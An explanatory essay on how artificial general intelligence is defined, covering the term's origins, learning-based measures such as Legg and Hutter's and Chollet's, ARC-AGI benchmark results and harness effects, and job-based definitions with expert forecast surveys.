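# Definitions of AGI and the "treat it like a person" test

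## What a definition of AGI has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can work on a wide range of problems, as a human can, whereas a narrower machine handles only the kind its makers built it for. Several AI companies have announced that they intend to build one. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes the usual idea as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, and adds that definitions vary. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter in terms of paid work. Other researchers define it by the ability to learn, or by a list of human abilities for a machine to match. Under the proposed "treat it like a person" test (the person test for short), a machine qualifies if people can successfully deal with it as they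 deal with a person, over time and across subjects.

The choice of definition also matters outside research, because some governments now refer to AGI in strategies and policies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that different definitions could change how officials apply those policies.

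### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper describes a future arms race in which self-replicating factories and automated planning would let rival states multiply their weapons so fast that each felt pressure to strike first. It defines a qualifying system as one that at least equals the human brain in complexity and speed, can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise need a human intelligence. For Gubrud, the system had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but it did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

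AI researchers arrived at the same term separately. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he liked the alternatives less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Other accounts differ in minor details. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss jointly, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives the year as 2001.

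One alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. Goertzel saw two drawbacks to this term: it implied that every existing program was "weak", which was an odd way to describe a chess player as good as IBM's Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. "General intelligence" also had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", the psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

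*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* came out at the end of 2006 with a 2007 copyright date. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) credits the book, and a series of AGI conferences that began in 2006, with gradually spreading the term. In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel contrast AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem proving. They wrote that AGI had been the original aim of the whole field, and that most researchers had given it up because it proved so hard. Mitchell remembers the term similarly, as an attempt to return to that aim. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI then, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from everybody else, although some of the supposedly narrow work, such as work on games,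 later helped the field advance.

The two origins of the term give it different meanings. Gubrud would have counted any machine that did the work. Pennachin and Goertzel had in mind a program that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". A machine that planned battles but had no inner life would be AGI in Gubrud's 1997 sense but not in Pennachin and Goertzel's 2007 sense.

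### Operational definitions and construct validity

An operational definition specifies a procedure and the result that decides whether a word applies. "Feverish" becomes operational once doctors agree to use it for a thermometer reading above 38 °C. "General in the way a human's is" is not operational, since two people could watch the same machine for a week and still disagree about whether it fits. To make it operational, somebody has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the machine with, and a pass mark.

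In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described AGI as flexible, general intelligence about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He named five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. According to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a single system would have to manage at least three of the five to qualify. Morris and colleagues welcome the tasks and think failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but they find it unclear whether passing them is enough to show that it is one.

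That doubt concerns construct validity, which is how well a test measures the quality it is named after. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss much the same problem as "external validity", using the example of the dispute over whether tests of "language understanding" measure any understanding of language. The problem is especially clear with exams. The bar exam is useful because people who pass it can usually do many other things that lawyers do. A machine that passes may lack those other abilities because, as Mitchell explains in Scientific American, a standardised test does not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly.

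A definition of AGI can be precise without being valid. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That rule is precise enough for an accountant to apply. But Apple, without AGI, made only about $3 billion less than that in 2024, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter history of the term.

Four more terms often come up in tests of current systems. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. An agent is a language model or a similar system that works toward a goal in many steps. It takes an action, such as running code or opening a file, receives the result and continues from there. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness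 is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act during a test. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so a result reflects both the model and the harness.

### The choices behind every definition

"Human level" means little unless it is clear which humans are the standard. The philosopher David Chalmers, writing about human-level AI in 2010, used the average human. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in a 2023 book, define AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Morris and colleagues use percentiles, and above their lowest grade they compare AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they compare its English writing with that of fluent, literate people rather than the whole population.

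Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which humans it is compared with. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues graded the leading language models, including ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT "Emerging", which requires a system to equal or slightly exceed an unskilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It fell short of "Competent", which requires at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, because it reached that level in short essays and simple programming but not in mathematics or factual accuracy. Two people could agree on the tasks, on judging performance alone, and on every score, yet one could call the 2023 ChatGPT an AGI because it matched an unskilled human while the other disagreed because it fell short of the median skilled adult, without either being wrong about what it could do.

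The choice of tasks is just as open. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee, which requires a body. Most definitions now leave the body out. Morris and colleagues argue that physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for generality, though they allow that a machine might need experience of the physical world to do well on some cognitive tasks. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined price, and a definition restricted to paid work counts them only so far as they show up in something that sells.

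A definition also has to settle what to measure. One option is performance, meaning what the machine does now. Another is learning. In 2015, Murray Shanahan described AGI as AI that is not specialised but can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. A system that started with ten thousand skills and never learned another would do very well on performance but fail Shanahan's criterion. A third option is the machine's effect on the world. METR cites 10% growth in world GDP as one such criterion, and mentions the related idea of transformative AI, which changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. But these effects depend on deployment, which law, cost or public resistance can delay for reasons unrelated to what the machine can do. Morris and colleagues therefore define AGI by a system's potential and don't require deployment.

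Forecasts of AGI depend partly on how it is defined. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two results from a survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires economic deployment as well as ability. Wording probably accounts for part of the 69-year gap, because Sarma and colleagues also report that differences in framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. They add that people with the same definition, training and data still disagree a good deal, so a shared definition would not resolve the disagreement about dates.

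Some definitions also set conditions on what goes on inside the machine. Gubrud's compares it with the brain in complexity and speed, and the 2007 book's includes feelings and worries. Morris and colleagues exclude such conditions because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. That leaves behavioural tests, which measure only what a system does. The best known is the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human by written conversation. Behavioural tests are far easier to run, but a memorised answer can look identical to a reasoned one, as Mitchell found with exams.

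Finally, a definition has to set a threshold. "Most tasks", "the vast majority" and "every task" are different thresholds, and Morris and colleagues, who chose "most", did not settle which tasks to count or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one. Some researchers prefer not to set a single threshold. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig proposed a scorecard with several dimensions, including topics, tasks and languages, and argued that that year's language models were already AGIs because they were so general. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to come with reliable performance. José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors had separated generality from performance entirely in 2021. They consider an agent fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low, so a weak agent with even abilities is more general than a strong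 agent with uneven ones.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that anyone can make these choices on technical grounds alone. They argue that intelligence is like health, because calling something intelligent involves a judgement about which abilities are worth having. They would prefer the field to stop treating AGI as its guiding goal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in Scientific American and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people. She says that different abilities can work against each other, as in young children, who learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Even if she is right, people will go on using the term "AGI", and we can still ask whether a given definition sorts cases sensibly.

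### Five test cases

AGI is supposed to be general in the way that human intelligence is, so a definition under which an ordinary adult lacks general intelligence is either wrong or about something else. For example, a definition might require the skill of the median professional in each of several fields, such as accounting, translation and programming. That would exclude her and almost everyone she knows. One can defend such a bar as an economic milestone or a warning of danger, but it doesn't mark the point at which intelligence becomes general. Her own intelligence isn't all that general either. Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation.

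A brain injury can leave a person unable to form new memories. She may still talk sensibly, reason, and practise the trade she learned when she was young, but an hour after a conversation she has forgotten it. Most people would readily call her intelligent. Pennachin and Goertzel expected an AGI to get better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them, and on a strict reading she does not qualify. Either general intelligence doesn't require lasting memory, or the definition needs to distinguish what she can work out within the hour from what she can remember the next day. The same issue arises for language models, because a model whose internal settings stay fixed after training retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless its harness stores it.

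The exam program gets full marks on one kind of exam and does nothing else. It cannot explain an answer, hold a conversation or take a different kind of exam. Hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent, so a definition that includes it uses the wrong criterion. The program is an extreme version of the narrow AI that Pennachin and Goertzel complained about. They wrote when some programs were good at chess or at checking proofs in a particular logic, but none were good at mathematical reasoning in general.

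An intelligent creature that is not human poses the opposite problem for definitions. It might learn, plan, build, and bargain with its neighbours, but have a body and way of life so foreign that it could never pass as human. If its intelligence is general, resemblance to humans cannot be necessary. Pennachin and Goertzel made this point about Turing's test, which they thought sufficient for general intelligence but not necessary. They argued that a program without a human body can hardly be expected to talk convincingly about having the flu, and that humans would do badly at imitating a pocket calculator.

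The fifth case is a frontier AI agent of 2026, one of the most capable language models in a harness that lets it work unattended for hours. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. Newer models have since exceeded that. Such agents are far above the human level in some tasks and far below it in others, so whether they count as AGI can depend on which tasks are tested. It can also depend on the harness, since an agent that keeps notes between sessions may pass a test of learning that the bare model would fail.

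## AGI as the ability to learn what is new

Shanahan's criterion, that an AGI can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, doesn't specify how to measure learning. Two mathematical definitions were meant to fill that gap. Shane Legg, who proposed the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published one in 2007. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, published the other in 2019, with a set of puzzles for testing machines. By all three accounts, intelligence is the ability to cope with the unfamiliar rather than a store of ready-made skills.

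### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from a definition in words: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment can be a game, an exam or almost any other problem. At each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out from the rewards which actions bring high rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but it may be zero or two if they are heavily biased. An intelligent player will notice the bias after some rounds and change its guess.

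The formal version adds up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
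- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets how much each environment counts, and every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment also has many explanations that fit what it has seen so far. The weights ensure that an agent that favors the simple ones does well on average.

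Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 10. Their weights are 2^(−3), or 1/8, and 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, so the simple one counts 128 times as much. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one has a universal intelligence of 1/1,024, or about 0.001. A modest learner that earns 0.6 in both gets 0.6 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 1/1,024, or about 0.076, which is about 77 times the specialist's score.

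Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores low for the same reason. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, so even perfect play adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

However, breadth matters less in this measure than the words "wide range" suggest. In the toy case, a narrower agent that earned 0.7 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 0.0875 and beat the modest learner. The same can happen in the full sum, because the weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so some finite set of the simplest ones always has nearly all of the total weight.

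Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the deeper obstacle is K. Any program that describes an environment shows that K is at most the length of that program. Proving that K is exactly that length requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell a program that will never stop from one that needs more time. Researchers can therefore lower their estimate of K, but in general they can't know when it has reached the true value. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the measure "only asymptotically computable". K also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable choices. But in the toy case, a change of seven bits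 would give both environments the same weight.

The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, 2^(−K(μ)) is one of many possible sets of weights, and an agent that ranks first under those weights might do worse in a world whose problems are mostly complicated.

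### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the reward, so an agent whose makers built in the rules of a game can score higher than one that has to learn them. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a measure of intelligence has to correct for such advantages, because developers can "buy" skill by writing the solution into the program or by supplying so much practice that the program has met nearly every situation before. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

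Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the test was from the practice. In outline, each task contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over all the tasks in the range. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could lead the system to the required skill. Value is how important the task is to the person doing the measuring. Skill is how well the system performs after training. Priors are the share of the task's solution that the system contains at the start. Experience is the relevant information in training that is still new to the system. A slow learner accumulates more experience on the way to the same skill because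 the same information stays new to it for longer.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that a system still has to find once it has its starting knowledge and the simplest program that works in training. Chollet gives the example of labelling points on a line "true" or "false". In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A program that kept both training points and copied the label of the nearest one would get it right. If the simplest rule had also worked in the test, the difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to the system's intelligence.

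For example, two systems might both start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 at a task with a value of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. The quick learner needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow learner needs 1.9 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. They would score the same on an ordinary benchmark because they end up with the same skill.

This definition handles most of the five test cases well. The exam program gets almost no credit because it starts with the answers. An ordinary adult does well because Chollet tests systems on the range of human tasks. The woman who cannot form lasting memories gets credit for whatever she can learn within the hour, since Chollet assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task afresh. The definition handles the intelligent creature with a foreign way of life less well. Legg and Hutter's measure applies to it as to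 any other agent, but Chollet's counts its intelligence only where its abilities overlap with ours. He accepts this because he thinks people can only meaningfully measure intelligence against tasks that matter to humans.

Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly. He claims only that it is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An elderly judge may learn new software very slowly and still reason better about a hard case than a quick student. Chollet would attribute much of her advantage to experience, whereas many people would call it intelligence.

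### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Since he could not compute the formula, Chollet designed puzzles that control some of its terms. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1, after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to move a shape until it touches another. The solver then gets a new grid and has three attempts to produce the matching one exactly.

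The puzzles need no language or schooling. They draw only on what some psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence, small numbers and basic geometry, so that people and machines start with similar prior knowledge. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits the experience a solver can gain from it. Every puzzle has its own rule and the organisers keep some puzzles private, so developers cannot prepare their systems for those.

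The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition, although the foundation later gave the top result as 53.5%. One successful technique was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its internal settings while it works on a new puzzle. Soon afterwards, OpenAI tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers). According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), o3 performed remarkably well on the original puzzles, and the 2024 competition had shown that a harder version was needed.

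ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grids as the original set but requires longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 in the original. The best of the 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%, far below the 85% required for the grand prize. A score reveals little about how a system achieved it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. That comparison concerns cost, whereas Chollet's formula concerns information.

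Developers could also get round the limit on experience. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a company can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models were trained this way, whether or not their makers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids of bare numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but it does not show how much of the model's score came from such practice.

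ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The foundation built 25 public games and 110 private ones, and made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public set would help less.

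The scoring also changed. For each level that a machine completes, the foundation divides the number of moves a human needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The aim is to penalise blind trial and error. In a 2025 preview competition, the two best entries had relied on searching through as many actions as possible, and the winner scored 12.58%.

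When the foundation launched the full version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any leading model, at 0.50%. The foundation contrasted this with humans' ability to solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed it, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from the records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

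### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

At first the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of whoever built the harness. It had seen that a special harness could give misleading results. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0.0% in another.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out in July that the official set-up itself affected scores. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the game's record once it grew too long. The model could still see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarized the older history instead of deleting it, the model's score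 on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it uses both settings in its ordinary products, so the gain did not come from strategies written for these games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's September 2026 tests of the model on private games in two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points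 more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. TNW also corrected a popular comparison, which it had made itself, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

Which score better measures learning depends on the comparison. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for a comparison with ordinary people, since human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra is more like the woman who cannot form new memories and has to rely on a notebook.

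In that harness, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The foundation found that once a leading model figures out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a human. It had expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they could solve the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling the result a "meaningful step change."

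The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people on the foundation's measure of efficiency, but ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear at launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games have fixed rules, definite endings and a single narrow format, while much of what people learn has none of these features. Astra's result is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games efficiently, but "any skill a human can" covers far more than games. Training on many similar games could also have helped Astra, although the differences between the public and private games make such training less useful.

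The drawback of this caution is that no single score can settle whether a machine is an AGI. The foundation calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" and builds a new version of the test whenever machines catch up with the old one. The closest thing to a final criterion would be that nobody can devise another test that is easy for people and hard for machines.

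Solving a problem that nobody has solved is a more demanding test of novelty than learning an unfamiliar game, and some people would make original discovery the standard for AGI. But a model can make a discovery and still do badly at unfamiliar games. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet the same model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The low score may be partly due to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* gives another possible reason, which is that reasoning models do best in fields that their training covers well and where a program can check the answers. In March 2026 the foundation considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach, and it is now exploring ways to test open-ended innovation. Discovery works better as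 evidence of exceptional ability than as a requirement for general intelligence, because such a requirement would exclude ordinary adults, who may never discover anything new to the world.

### The objection that humans are specialised

Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation both use humans as their model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny that humans are general at all. They argue that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people seem general to themselves only because they do not notice what they cannot do. They consider Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. A program that beats him easily is not especially hard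 to write.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They claim that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory, data and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

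They are right on that narrower point, and Chollet had said much the same in 2019. People are good at finding a short route between points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one, and they can barely reason about shapes in four dimensions. He compared intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but would not survive on Venus. He concluded that generality comes in degrees and is always relative to some range of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues call it a contradiction to describe such an ability as "general", but that is mostly a dispute about the word. People already use "general" for abilities that have limits, as in "general practitioner".

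A program that beats Carlsen at chess shows that humans can be weak at a particular task. It doesn't show that humans are narrow, because the program can only play chess, while Carlsen can also learn to drive, cook or speak another language. People usually mean that range when they call human intelligence general.

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to Legg and Hutter's definition, arguing that no machine with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem that all methods do equally well on average across every possible problem. But the theorem gives every problem the same weight, whereas Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight than complex ones. Their measure also ranks agents without setting a pass mark, so an agent can rank above another without being good at everything.

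The paper proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that they do and can also do tasks that humans can't. It suggests measuring progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but raises the target above human level. Somebody must still decide which tasks are important, much as somebody must assign each task a value under Chollet's definition.

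### Generality relative to a set of tasks

If human intelligence is general only over some range of tasks, calling a machine general may mean little until someone specifies the range. Majumdar (2026) makes this argument formally in *The Relativity of AGI*. He treats "this agent is an AGI" as incomplete unless it comes with a family of tasks, a task distribution (how often each task comes up), a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, memory and time.

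Majumdar proves that an agent can qualify under one distribution and fail under another. His proof uses two distributions with a single task each, one that the agent does well and one that it does badly. This settles the point in principle, but a single task is too narrow to test general intelligence. It would take experiments to find out whether the same machine could qualify under one broad, realistic set of human tasks and fail under another.

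Majumdar also argues that general competence is fragile. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail on up to 5% of tasks. If there is any task the agent cannot do, replacing 6% of the tasks with that one will disqualify it. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes can have this effect, but his proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate. A tiny change is enough to disqualify an agent that already fails on exactly 5% of tasks, but an agent that fails on only 1% would still qualify after any change to less than four percentage points of the distribution. This fragility is a reason to require a comfortable margin above the pass mark.

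A further result is that an agent would have to be good at every task to be general under every distribution of tasks, and no human is good at everything. A distribution can consist entirely of the agent's worst task, so its guaranteed average performance is only as high as its performance on that task. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI without a stated distribution are undefined rather than false.

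The argument is strongest against people who announce AGI without defining it. Legg and Hutter already specify a distribution, because the weights 2^(−K(μ)) fix how much every environment counts. Chollet requires a range of tasks and a value for each. But neither can show that their choice is the only correct one, and a different choice could change which of two machines scores higher.

Anyone who uses ARC-AGI-3 to judge whether a machine learns as well as a person has to decide how much the machine may remember. Astra played the same private games for both of its scores, but one harness let it keep its reasoning from move to move and the other let it keep only its notes. If the pass mark were 90%, Astra would pass with the first harness and fail with the second.

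## AGI as the ability to do a person's job

Another group of definitions is based on useful work rather than tasks with no practical use in themselves, such as learning an unfamiliar game. Under these definitions, a machine counts as an AGI once it can do the jobs that people do for pay. Part of the appeal is that employers already judge every day whether work is good enough to pay for, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to do it.

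### From the employment test to OpenAI's charter

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested in 2005 that the field replace Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his criterion that a program passes if it can do the jobs humans ordinarily do, with progress measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. Nilsson's lecture slides present the test alongside Turing's and list sample jobs, including convention planner, receptionist, financial examiner, programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. The last two need a body, so a program that only reads and writes could not fully pass.

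Nilsson argued for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a separate program for each job. If his employment test counted only the jobs a system could already do, a large enough collection of narrow programs would pass, while an ordinary adult would fail because she can do one or two jobs at most.

*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, considers the employment test even more demanding than the test Goertzel proposed in 2012, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do and earns a degree. Earning a degree mostly tests learning, whereas an employee also has to be useful to somebody.

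Expert surveys took up the same idea under the name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI). For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They avoided the term AGI because it would have tied the survey to one group of researchers, and "human-level" because they expected it to provoke resistance. They defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of such a machine by 2040.

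A later survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), kept the term HLMI but redefined it to require that unaided machines "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition is much stricter because it covers every task instead of most professions, and requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers instead of matching a typical human. A forecast for HLMI therefore means little unless we know which definition the respondents saw. Even Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to a forecast that researchers made under the stricter definition.

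In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey produced the forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They define labour as fully automated when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 69-year gap is odd, because a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Sarma and colleagues mention the need for deployment, but that explains the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", which Grace and colleagues gave for both questions.

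Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a hard case may well give a later date. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, gives the results of the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Both dates had moved earlier, to 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, but they were still 56 years apart.

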